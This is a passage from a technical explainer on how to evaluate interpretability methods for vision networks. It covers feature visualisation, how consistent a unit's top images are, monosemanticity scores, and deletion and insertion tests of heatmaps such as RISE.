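*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check on Inception-V1 with 50 classes, and conventional visualisations failed again. The paper's own method did much better. It starts from a photograph x₀ instead of random pixels and maximises:

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

Here h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer, so the penalty keeps the new image's activations in that layer close to the photograph's. The method applies the same random crops and noise to both images at each step.

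The experiment generated 1,751 images for each of five values of λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. Each image started from a photograph and was correlated with the other photographs of its class. With moderate values of λ, the images correlated better with the photographs than the photographs did with each other. With λ at zero, the images became more like ordinary feature visualisations. Strong penalties gave excellent scores in early layers but worse scores in later ones.

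The penalty accounts for part of this success, since it keeps the activations in one of the tested layers close to a real photograph's. A score above 1 is also less impressive than it sounds, because s isn't the highest similarity an image can reach. Suppose the activations for each cat photograph consist of a pattern common to all cats plus independent variation, and the pattern accounts for a quarter of the variance. Two photographs then correlate at 0.25, but the pattern alone correlates with each photograph at √0.25 = 0.5. An image that exaggerates what cats have in common can therefore score higher than a real cat photograph.

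Accentuation can also add things the photograph didn't contain. When the target was the "school bus" unit and the starting photograph showed an iguana, the image changed substantially, even though the iguana had inhibited that unit. Someone who saw only the result might think the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. The paper therefore recommends using an attribution map to hide changes in regions that didn't contribute to the unit's original response.

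VITAL also makes its images more like photographs, by matching activations in up to five layers. Görgün and colleagues made a two-dimensional map of the activations in ResNet-50's last hidden layer for images of five dog breeds. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the correct breed's cluster, while the Fourier images all fell at one point away from any photograph. DeepInversion's images also fell in the correct clusters, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them. Scores from layers that VITAL doesn't match would test it more independently than this map does.

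Images from a diffusion model need the same check, even when they look natural. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports that hidden neurons in InceptionV3 activate differently on real photographs than on images from Stable Diffusion.

The Inception-V1 results come from a convolutional network more than ten years old. Geirhos and colleagues point out that other networks might behave differently, so the same two thirds of layers may not fail in a vision transformer. To test a hidden unit or a sparse-autoencoder feature, a researcher could replace the class with the unit's top-activating photographs. For channel 212, she would first have to separate the photographs of fences from those of teapots, because mixing them would lower s and make the lattice's score harder to interpret.

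### When the highest point determines the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also ask when a visualisation could be reliable in principle. They treat a unit as a function of the image and assume that the optimiser works perfectly. A researcher sees the images that give the highest and lowest activations, learns those two values, and must then predict the activation for any other image.

Someone who always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations will never be wrong by more than half the range. By the main theorem, no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error for several broad kinds of function.

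To see why, suppose a line of images changes gradually from a blank frame, with an activation of 0, to the lattice, with an activation of 48. One possible unit stays at 0 until the middle of the line and then climbs to 48, while another reaches 48 by the middle and stays there. Both units have the same visualisations, so any single guess at the middle image's activation is wrong by at least 24 for one of them. The researcher can't even tell whether the activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value, the easiest prediction the theory considers.

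The second column below gives the theoretical answer for that easiest prediction. The third is a rough judgement about real networks.

| Assumption about the unit | Can she always tell whether an activation is closer to the highest or the lowest? | Does it fit trained units? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | Yes |
| It minimises average error on some training data | No | Roughly |
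| It consists of linear pieces joined together | No | Yes, in many convolutional networks |
| Brightening pixels only ever raises the activation, or only ever lowers it | No | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No | Not in general |
| It never changes faster than a known limit | Only if the limit is low | Rarely with a low enough limit |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
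| It is a weighted "sum" of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | No |
| It is constant | Yes | Only if it never responds to anything |

Visualisation surprisingly fails even for a function as simple as a weighted sum of several pixels. If unit A responds to the brightness of pixel 1 and unit B to the darkness of pixel 2, an image with pixel 1 white and pixel 2 black activates both units fully, and the reverse image activates neither. A and B can therefore have identical visualisations, even though an all-white image activates A fully and B not at all.

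A regulariser solves this particular problem. If the penalty is λ times the squared distance from a mid-grey image g, the optimiser returns g + w/(2λ), where w is the list of pixel weights, as long as the result stays within the allowed brightness range. Pixel 2 then stays grey in A's image, and pixel 1 stays grey in B's. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make prediction reliable for weighted sums of pixels like these, but trained units are far more complicated.

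The limit on how fast the activation changes is the most interesting assumption for real networks. The impossibility result applies when this limit is at least twice the average slope between the images with the lowest and highest activation. Ordinary networks are probably much steeper than that in places, since the tiny pixel changes in adversarial examples can greatly change their outputs.

The assumption about training data allows any data at all, and the proof uses images with uniformly random pixels and labels chosen to suit the function. Real units learn from photographs, which may make such functions uncommon. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn, but they leave open how often this happens. The theorems also measure error on the worst possible image, which need not resemble a photograph. They prove that a visualisation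 comes with no guarantee, but most visualisations could still be useful.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that units are easier to interpret when they behave more linearly. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they started the optimisation from each of 20 top-activating photographs and measured how sharply the direction of steepest increase in activation turned from step to step. People had tended to find units easier to interpret when this direction turned less during the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36). The correlation was weaker when measured over all 512 steps, and how far the path strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence.

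### Cause or coincidence

*Feature Visualization* defends optimisation on the grounds that it separates causes from coincidences. This depends on the optimiser adding a tiger only if that raises a(x), and the advantage shrinks as images become more natural. The article places methods on a scale from no regularisation to photographs from a dataset. Weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but produces images less connected to how the network behaves in practice, while strong regularisation produces realistic images but risks bringing the correlations back. Photographs also let a researcher look at moderate activations as well as the highest ones. They pass the path check by definition, but the impossibility results still apply to them, since two units can share the ten photographs that activate them most and respond very differently to others.

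Optimised images can still reveal a background when the network uses it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimised images for concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that represent a concept such as "boat". Vectors from a classification method produced images with more water around boats and more road around cars than vectors from a segmentation method did. Typical photographs for each vector showed the same difference. This comparison was visual and used concept vectors rather than single neurons.

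The lattice activates channel 212, but different features may usually activate it in natural images, and the lattice would not reveal them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining them with photographs and other methods.

To decide between the two views for a given unit, a researcher can make the same edits to the visualisation and to strongly activating photographs. If the visualisation isolates the usual cause, an edit that removes most of its activation should do the same to the photographs. With the invented weights for channel 212, and photographs that all show tigers behind fences, the results would be:

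| Edit | Activation of the lattice | Average activation of the photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48 | 12 |
| Remove the colour | 8 | 12 |
| Erase the lines but keep the colours | 40 | 0 |
| Erase the tiger | – | 12 |

The lattice correctly showed that the tiger doesn't affect the neuron's activation. But most of the activation the lattice produces comes from its colour, which doesn't affect the neuron's response to the photographs. If the lattice had isolated the usual cause, erasing the lines would have removed most of the activation in both columns. A real experiment should also erase unrelated patches of the same size, because editing an image can itself change a neuron's activation.

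Choosing what to edit is harder in a vision transformer because each layer mixes information from across the whole image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied sparse-autoencoder features in CLIP's vision transformer. They found that the patch where a feature was most active often only appeared alongside whatever caused the response. They used attribution to find the patches responsible, then tested them by inserting them into images. These patches restored or suppressed the feature's activation more effectively than the most active patches did. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose. Inserting the mouth alone would be a misleading test, so a researcher also has to try combinations of patches.

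## How consistent are the images produced for one neuron?

If an image optimised for channel 212 shows a lattice, another made with a different random seed or method may look nothing like it. The method could be unreliable, or the channel could respond to more than lattices. To tell which, a researcher has to make three separate comparisons: between images from one method with different random seeds, between images from different methods, and between the photographs that activate the channel most strongly.

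### Three sources of variation

A random seed fixes the random numbers a program uses, including the noise from which an optimiser starts. If only the seed changes and the images differ, the optimiser has stopped at different peaks in the neuron's activation. The activations show whether the neuron responds strongly to each image. For example, channel 212's strongest photograph gives an activation of 12. If eight seeds produce lattices at 48 and two produce teapots at 32, the channel responds strongly to both. If the teapots reach only 5, the search probably got stuck.

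Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence, since different starting points often lead to similar images anyway. Agreement is even more likely with a method like VITAL, which matches the same reference photographs on every run.

Different methods have different priors, so they will produce somewhat different images for any unit. The Fourier method might produce a pink and green lattice where a diffusion model produces a grey fence. If both images activate the unit strongly, the crossing lines in both are a better candidate for the feature it usually responds to than the colours, which appear in only one.

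Top-activating photographs don't come from a generator, so a faulty generator can't explain why they differ. They may differ because the unit is polysemantic or because its one feature occurs in many settings. But the top nine photographs give a narrow view, since they show only the most extreme activations. Bykov and colleagues sample strong activations more broadly by dividing the dataset into equal blocks and taking the strongest photograph from each. Suppose 50,000 photographs are ranked by how strongly they activate channel 212, and 160 photographs of teapots are spread evenly between ranks 60 and 400. The top nine would contain no teapots, but the strongest photographs from 50 random blocks would include about seven.

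| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Seeds disagree, and some of the images activate the unit weakly | The optimiser is unreliable |
| Seeds disagree, all the images activate the unit strongly, and the photographs fall into the same groups | The unit is polysemantic |
| Seeds agree, but the photographs fall into several groups | The generator may have missed a meaning |
| Seeds agree and the photographs agree, but methods disagree | The methods' priors determine much of what the images look like |

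### Which images count as similar?

All these comparisons require a measure of how similar two images are. The simplest is the average squared difference between their pixels. By this measure, a pattern of black and white stripes is completely different from the same pattern moved sideways by one stripe, although most people would call the two the same.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the two images' activations in several layers of a classifier. At each position, it scales each image's activations to length 1, squares the difference in every channel, multiplies the square by a weight for that channel and adds up the results. It then averages over positions and sums over layers. A low value means the images are alike. Its designers fitted the weights to people's judgments of which of two distorted versions of an image patch was closer to the original. LPIPS still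 compares matching positions, so it mostly measures differences in local edges and textures.

DreamSim compares images using a single embedding for each, which combines embeddings from several models, including CLIP and DINO. Its designers adjusted these models to match people's judgements of synthetic images. The Machine Interpretability Score, an automatic substitute for tests with human participants, uses DreamSim.

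A researcher can also use the embeddings from CLIP or DINO without adjusting them, and calculate their cosine similarity:

s(x, y) = e(x)·e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖)

Here e(x) is the embedding of image x. The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, so it tends to give high similarities to pairs of images that people would describe in the same words. DINO was trained on images alone, and its embeddings tend to keep more visual detail.

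The last two columns below are rough expectations, not measurements.

| Measure | What mainly makes two images alike | A pink lattice and a grey one | A wire fence and a tennis racket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel difference | The same colours in the same places | Different | Different |
| LPIPS | Similar edges and textures in roughly the same places | Fairly alike | Mostly different |
| DreamSim | Similar objects, colours and layout | Fairly alike | Mostly different |
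| CLIP or DINO embedding | The same kind of object or scene | Alike | Different |

None of these measures would reliably detect that a fence and a racket both contain mesh, so channel 212's photographs could look inconsistent even if it responded only to mesh. A unit that responds to pink next to green would pose a similar problem for embeddings, since its photographs might show flowers, sweets and clothing. The researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results, and use more than one if the unit's feature is unknown.

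Measuring consistency by class label is stricter still. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the share of top-activating images that belong to their most frequent class. If the dataset labels channel 212's five photographs of tigers behind fences as "tiger", its top nine images score 5/9, and that score is based on a class that is only coincidental to what the channel responds to.

The average cosine similarity between images also depends on the encoder (the network that computes the embeddings). In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) report averages of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 for DINOv3. A similarity of 0.5 between two photographs is therefore slightly below average for CLIP but far above average for DINOv3.

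Encoders can also perform poorly on synthetic images. CLIP rarely recognised the intended class in Görgün and colleagues' Fourier images, so a low CLIP similarity between a Fourier image and a photograph may only mean that CLIP failed to recognise what the Fourier image shows.

### Comparing a unit with other units

Within-unit similarity, W, is the average similarity over all pairs of a unit's n images:

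W = 2/(n(n−1)) · Σ s(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

Between-unit similarity, B, is the average over all pairs with one image from this unit and one from another unit. The separation is W − B.

Suppose the three images for unit A have an average similarity of 0.75 to each other, the three for unit B have an average of 0.55, and the average similarity between A's images and B's images is 0.45. The separation is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 for A and 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 for B.

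W can be high for reasons unrelated to the unit. Fourier images tend to have saturated colours and repeating patterns regardless of the unit. A diffusion model trained only on faces, like the one Zhou and colleagues tried, would produce a very consistent set of faces for every unit. W would be high for all units, but B would also be high, and the separations would be close to zero.

To get a null baseline, the researcher pools the images that one method made for many units, randomly divides them into sets of the original size, and calculates W for each set. The images in each set share the generator's style but don't all come from the same unit. If the shuffled sets average 0.45 and 95% of them score below 0.57, unit A's 0.75 is well above the range that style alone usually produces, but unit B's 0.55 is within it.

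Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, applied a similar control to an automatic score. For this score, a language model reads captions of image patches and predicts how strongly each patch activates a feature. The average score was 0.35 with the correct captions and −0.01 with shuffled ones.

Shuffling can't show whether a difference in style between units has an irrelevant cause. For example, if all of unit A's images start from almost the same noise, they may share a layout that other units' images lack. Using the same list of varied seeds for every unit prevents this. Separation also depends on which units are compared. If A responds to fences and B to fishing nets, their separations will be small because the units are related, even if each has consistent images. An average over many random units from the same layer is a fairer baseline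 than a single neighbour.

To compare two methods, a researcher can take a unit's MACO image and look for the most similar image among the Fourier images of 100 units, including that unit. Random guessing would find the unit's own image 1% of the time. All 100 candidates share the Fourier style, so the style doesn't help identify the match.

### A permutation test

With three images per unit, separations of 0.30 and 0.10 could be luck. A permutation test measures how often a random division of the same images would separate them as well. For units A and B:

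1. Average the two within-unit similarities and subtract the similarity across the units: (0.75 + 0.55)/2 − 0.45 = 0.20.
2. Put all six images together and divide them into two groups of three in every possible way.
3. Calculate the same number for each division.
4. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the real one, that score at least 0.20.

Choosing three of the six images also determines the other group, so the 20 possible choices give only 10 different divisions. If every pair of images has exactly the average similarity for its type, the other nine divisions each score about −0.02. The real division is clearly the best, but its p-value is 1/10, the lowest possible with three images per unit, however distinct the units are.

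Four images per unit give 35 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. Ten images give 92,378 divisions, which lowers it to about 0.00001. A computer can check all the divisions or a few thousand chosen at random. A researcher who tests many units also has to correct for the number of tests.

A test of unit A's separation alone would treat the two groups differently, so all 20 choices would count and the p-value could be as low as 0.05. The researcher should choose which test to use before looking at the images, because switching to whichever version gives the lower p-value defeats the purpose of the test.

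The test also assumes that, if the units made no difference, any image could equally well have had either unit's label. Ten crops of one photograph, or ten images optimised together to differ from each other, break this assumption. A small p-value shows only that the two units' images differ. With ten images per unit, even a separation of 0.02 might be statistically significant, so the size of the separation needs reporting too.

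### Weighting images by activation

Any fixed number of top images suits some units better than others, since one unit may respond to 20 photographs in a dataset and another to 2,000. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid choosing a number by including every image and weighting it by activation. They first rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With wᵢ as the rescaled activation of image i, the monosemanticity score is:

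MS = Σ wᵢ wⱼ s(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σ wᵢ wⱼ, summed over all pairs of different images

Suppose two photographs of koalas have weights of 1 and a photograph of a car has a weight of 0.2. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the car photograph. The score is (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67, compared with an unweighted average of 0.37.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the total number of pairs instead of the total weight, but the paper's results don't fit it. Under that formula, a feature that responds equally to 50 identical photographs out of 50,000 would score about 0.000001, while Pach and colleagues report features that score 1.00. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the score to satellite images, describes it as a weighted average, which divides by the total weight.

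The difference may have affected later work. Chiaburu and colleagues report very low average scores, from 0.0004 to 0.106. Their scores fell as the autoencoder became sparser for all nine combinations of dataset and vision model, whereas Pach and colleagues' average rose from 0.07 with 50 active features per image to 0.37 with one. The two groups may have used different formulas, since dividing by all pairs would automatically lower the score of sparse features. Chiaburu and colleagues also trained on image patches instead of whole images, which could also explain the discrepancy. Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation between the monosemanticity score and their language-model score, but this result would mean little if the monosemanticity scores mostly reflected sparsity.

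Pach and colleagues compared their score with human judgments in 1,000 questions. For each question, three people saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". With DINOv2 as the encoder, the majority chose the higher-scoring unit 56% of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93% when they differed by 0.5 to 0.6. For the largest gaps, the main text gives 93.5%, but the appendix gives 100% of 63 pairs. The score is therefore good at identifying large differences, but a gap below 0.1 predicts people's choices only slightly better than chance.

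The scale of MS depends on the encoder. In the last layer of CLIP, the features of one sparse autoencoder had an average MS of 0.23 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.62 with a smaller CLIP model. The layer's ordinary neurons averaged 0.01 and 0.48, respectively. Rescaling the features' scores as (MS − b)/(1 − b), where b is the ordinary neurons' average for the same encoder, gives 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with the smaller CLIP model, which removes most of the apparent gap between the encoders.

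The ordinary neurons' scores hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 using DINOv2. The rescaling may explain this. Many of these neurons take both negative and positive values, so an image with an unremarkable activation can get a weight of about 0.4. Suppose a neuron gives 100 koala photographs a weight of 1 and 49,900 other photographs a weight of 0.4. Pairs of koala photographs make up only 0.0025% of the total weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of the whole dataset, even though the neuron's top 100 images all show koalas. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the original dimensions likewise scored the same as a feature that is equally active everywhere.

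A low monosemanticity score therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary neuron's top images have little in common. Comparing neurons with sparse-autoencoder features on their top images alone would be fairer, because both would have the same number of images. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also included a baseline autoencoder with a frozen decoder, so training did not adjust its feature directions. This baseline reached much of the trained autoencoder's score, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that training found meaningful directions.

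A perfect score can also come from very few images. In Pach and colleagues' widest autoencoders, the best feature always scored 1.00, which requires nearly identical images. A feature that responds only to two copies of one photograph would also score 1.00, so researchers should report the number of images that activate the unit alongside the score.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that doesn't need a separate encoder. For each image, they list the sparse-autoencoder features with above-average activation. The similarity of two images is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two images share 6 features and each has 2 others, their similarity is 6/10 = 0.6. A feature's score is the average similarity between the images that activate it. On DINOv3, this score had a rank correlation above 0.75 with the monosemanticity score in 16 of 18 autoencoders.

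Their examples include a DINOv3 feature whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food. Its monosemanticity score was about 0.3, well above the encoder's baseline of 0.07, but it scored only 0.05 on the new measure. However, the new measure also gives higher scores when images share a context. A feature for birds' wings would score well partly because beaks and feathers usually appear in the same photographs. A mesh feature that responds to fences, rackets and fishing nets would score badly, even though it has one meaning.

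### SemanticLens's four measures

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses only a unit's top-activating images and removes irrelevant background by cropping out areas whose value on an attribution map is below 1% of the maximum. An encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2 then turns each crop into an embedding.

| Measure | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Clarity of one unit | n/(n−1) · (‖ū‖² − 1/n) |
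| Similarity of two units | Cosine similarity between their average embeddings |
| Redundancy of a group of units | Each unit's highest similarity to any other unit, averaged over the group |
| Polysemanticity of one unit | 1 − cosine similarity between the summed embeddings of two clusters |

In the formula for clarity, ū is the average of the embeddings after each is scaled to length 1. Clarity equals W with cosine similarity, but can be computed without comparing every pair. Unit A's three images have an average similarity of 0.75, so ‖ū‖² is (3 + 6 × 0.75)/9 = 0.833, and the clarity is 1.5 × (0.833 − 0.333) = 0.75.

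The SemanticLens researchers checked three of the measures in online user studies:

| Measure | Participants' task | Results kept after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | Find the odd one out among three sets of ten images, two of which came from the same neuron | 59 of 108 |
| Clarity | Judge how easy it is to understand what ten images have in common | 74 of 90 |
| Polysemanticity | Decide how many themes appear in 20 images | 85 of 108 |

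The paper reports correlations above 0.74 between the measures and people's judgements. It gives the number of participants as 218, which matches the number of results kept, so it probably leaves out the 88 results the researchers removed. They removed people who did badly on questions with a known answer, which is reasonable for online workers paid per task. But in the similarity study they also removed people whose confidence tended to rise as they rated the images more similar (a correlation above 0.15). Removing people for an unexpected pattern in their ratings may have made the agreement look stronger than it would be for people in general.

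The odd-one-out task also directly tests whether image sets for the same neuron are more similar than sets for different neurons. Participants identified the odd set 85.6% of the time. Choosing the two sets with the most similar embeddings as the matching pair was correct over 97% of the time. This is close to a best case for embeddings, because the neurons came from the layer just before the output of ImageNet classifiers, where many neurons respond to particular kinds of object.

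Comparisons between models need more caution. SemanticLens reported lower clarity for vision transformers than for ResNets, but it cropped the transformers' images using enlarged activation maps because its usual attribution method wasn't available for them. Background left in the crops could account for some of the difference. Larger models also had higher redundancy, but this could be partly because the measure uses each unit's closest match, and a unit with 2,000 possible partners is more likely to have a close match by chance than one with 500. Sampling the same number of units from each model would remove this effect.

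Averages over a layer also give rarely active units the same weight as the most important ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that, in sparse autoencoders for language models, the features making up the largest share of the activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the others. The same may or may not be true of vision models.

### Clusters and separate meanings

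A low within-unit similarity could mean that a unit has two clear meanings or one vague one. Suppose a unit's 20 images are ten fences and ten teapots, with a similarity of 0.5 within each kind and 0.1 between them. Its clarity is 0.29. If every pair of a second unit's 20 images has a similarity of 0.29, its clarity is also 0.29. When we divide each set into two groups of ten, the polysemanticity score is 0.82 for the first unit and 0.20 for the second.

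SemanticLens's user study supports looking at clusters. The polysemanticity score was a better predictor of how many themes participants saw than either clarity or the increase in clarity after dividing the images into clusters.

A clustering program that has to produce two clusters will split any set of images into two groups that look as different as possible. The second unit in the example would therefore score somewhat above 0.20 in practice. To find out what counts as a high score, a researcher can run the same program on images from units with one obvious theme, and on sets that mix the images of two such units. SemanticLens showed participants both kinds of set as an attention check. If single units score up to 0.35 and mixtures score at least 0.6, a score of 0.3 is no evidence that a unit has a second meaning.

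Real clusters should also appear in new photographs. A researcher can find the clusters in half of the photographs that strongly activate a unit, then test whether the other half falls into the same two groups. The photographs should cover a range of strong activations, not only the highest.

Even stable clusters don't always correspond to separate meanings. Fences with tigers and tennis rackets on courts would probably form two clusters, although channel 212 responds to the mesh in both. The researcher can test this by erasing the crossing lines. If that removes the response in both clusters, they share a cause. The teapots have no mesh, so the response to them needs another explanation. The researcher could start one optimisation from a teapot photograph and another from a fence photograph, and see whether the images remain different while both reach a high activation.

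## How can a neuron's heatmaps be scored and compared?

Photographs of fences and tennis rackets may both activate channel 212 because they contain mesh, and heatmaps offer a quick way to check. If the bright areas cover the wires in one photograph and the strings in the other, mesh probably activates the channel in both. But different methods can produce different heatmaps for the same channel and photograph, so researchers need a way to decide which heatmap to trust.

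### Aiming a heatmap at a unit

Most heatmap methods were designed to explain a classifier's output, such as its score for "tiger". To explain a unit, a researcher replaces that output with the unit's activation a(x) and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

An activation map only needs to be enlarged to the size of the image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) places each grid value at the centre of the patch of pixels that can affect it, then fills in the pixels between with weighted averages. Enlarging adds no information, so a 7 by 7 grid stretched over 224 by 224 pixels still contains only 49 measurements.

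A gradient map shows how quickly a(x) would change if each pixel changed slightly, not how much each pixel contributes to the current activation. In the earlier example, a fence gave three channels activations of 3, 2 and 0, which channel 212 multiplied by 2, 3 and 4. Those multipliers are the gradients, and the largest is for pink and green contrast, which the photograph doesn't contain. Multiplying each gradient by the channel's activation gives the actual contributions, 6, 6 and 0. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the activation in a similar way and continues down to the pixels. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's grid in an earlier layer by that channel's average gradient and adds up the grids.

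Gradients also miss effects that appear only after a large change. Suppose a unit outputs 10 if it detects at least one wheel and 0 otherwise, and a photograph shows two wheels. Small changes to either wheel have no effect, so the gradient is zero everywhere. Covering one wheel has no effect either.

RISE avoids this problem by covering many parts of the photograph at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use the following procedure:

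1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with zeros and ones at random, with equal chances.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to make a mask slightly larger than the photograph, and crop it at a random position.
3. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which turns the hidden parts black, and record the output.
4. Repeat with thousands of masks (4,000 for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50) and average the masks, weighting each by its output.

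With a unit's activation as the output, the value at pixel p is:

S(p) = Σ a(x⊙Mᵢ)·Mᵢ(p) / (N·E[M])

N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(p) is the value of mask i at pixel p, ⊙ multiplies the photograph by the mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value, which is 0.5 here. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that S(p) is the average output when pixel p stays visible, if we ignore the partly transparent edges of the masks.

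If the masks hide each wheel independently half the time, a pixel on either wheel gets a value of 10, because the unit always responds when that wheel is visible. A pixel anywhere else gets 7.5, because at least one wheel is visible three quarters of the time. RISE therefore highlights both wheels, but against a background of 7.5 rather than 0. A value below the background would suggest that the region suppresses the unit.

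| Heatmap | What it shows | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation map | Where the unit is active | Which pixels caused the activation |
| Gradient | Which small changes would affect the activation | The effect of removing a whole object |
| Gradient times activation, or relevance propagation | How the activation divides among its inputs | What the unit would do without one of them |
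| RISE | The average activation when a region is visible | Details smaller than a grid cell |

Colin and colleagues made RISE heatmaps for their sparse-autoencoder features. For channel 212, each RISE cell would be 32 pixels wide, so the map would cover both the fence's wires and the gaps between them. It also couldn't separate the fence from a tiger directly behind it, because any mask that hides one also hides the other.

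RISE is also slow. In tests reported in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), it took 12.8 seconds on average, compared with 0.008 seconds for a plain gradient. However, running a masked photograph through the network once gives the activations of all its units, so a researcher can map a hundred units on the same photograph in little more time than one.

### Deletion and insertion

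If a heatmap is faithful, removing its brightest regions should reduce the activation quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a score for classifier outputs. For a unit, the test works like this:

1. Record the unit's activation on the original photograph.
2. Divide the photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by the heatmap.
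3. Replace the highest-ranked square with random colours and record the activation again.
4. Continue down the ranking. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image.
5. Average the drop from the original activation over all the steps, including step zero.

They repeated the process ten times because the colours were random, and compared each heatmap with a random order of squares.

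Suppose a photograph of a fence has only four squares:

| Squares replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the heatmap's order | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| In random order | 12 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 5.4 |

Dividing by the original activation makes units with different scales comparable, and here it gives 0.65 and 0.45. The useful number is the difference, 0.20, because even a random order scores 0.45. This is partly because almost any damage to a photograph chosen for its high activation will lower that activation.

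In Samek and colleagues' experiment on 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets, layer-wise relevance propagation scored best on all three. On one dataset, gradient maps scored worse than a random order.

Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability as the most important pixels are removed, so lower is better. Their insertion score starts from a blurred photograph and restores the most important pixels first, so higher is better. On ResNet-50, their method, RISE, scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. This comparison somewhat favours RISE, because RISE makes its maps by blacking out parts of the image, and the deletion test also blacks out parts of the image.

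Møller and colleagues use a formula for deletion that removes the least important pixels first. If insertion and deletion also use the same replacement for hidden pixels, they produce the same images in opposite orders, and Møller and colleagues prove that they give the same information. Removing the most important pixels first produces different images and is a separate test.

For a convolutional channel, the curves also depend on how the researcher reduces its grid of activations to one number, a(x). The mean falls gradually as parts of the fence disappear, but the maximum can stay high until nearly the end if one patch of fence remains. The same heatmap would then get a worse deletion score and a better insertion score with the maximum than with the mean.

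The size of the removed regions should also suit the heatmap's resolution. *NObSP* (2026) tests class activation maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, by removing regions instead of single pixels, because the maps are too coarse to rank single pixels. RISE heatmaps and enlarged activation maps are also too coarse for this.

### Masked photographs are unnatural

A photograph with black or randomly coloured squares is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the activation may fall because the image is strange, not because the covered region mattered. The activation may even rise, since if channel 212 responds to pink next to green, random colours will sometimes activate it, and the edge of a grey square might too.

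Tests that restore parts of an image usually start from a blurred copy, because restoring a region on a plain background gives it a sharp outline that can mislead the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region, which a classifier might mistake for a balloon. They don't use blurring to delete regions, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

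The best replacement also depends on the unit. Blurring removes thin wires but preserves large areas of colour, so it would work well for a unit that responds to mesh and badly for one that responds to blue. A researcher who doesn't know what the unit responds to can't choose the best replacement in advance, so they should report results for several.

Møller and colleagues did this for three heatmap methods on the classifier ConvNeXt. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area:

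| Hidden pixels replaced with | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The scores change a lot across the three replacements, but the ranking stays the same. This is reassuring, although Ra-NEM, the paper's own method, had an advantage because it trains a second network to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion with all three. The ranking did change with the classifier. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE came first.

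Another remedy, which takes more compute, is to retrain the network on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The ROAR method hides the most important pixels in every training image, trains a new network on the results and measures how much accuracy drops. ROAR can't score a single heatmap, and it doesn't work for hidden units, because the same channel in the new network may respond to something completely different.

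Even a good score doesn't show that the unit responded for the usual reason. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises maps directly for insertion, then examines the hidden computation behind the score. It treats a high insertion score only as evidence that the visible pixels are enough to restore the output along that particular sequence of masked images. For a hidden unit, a researcher could compare the earlier layers' activations on the masked and original photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues did for feature visualisations.

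### Do the scores agree with each other?

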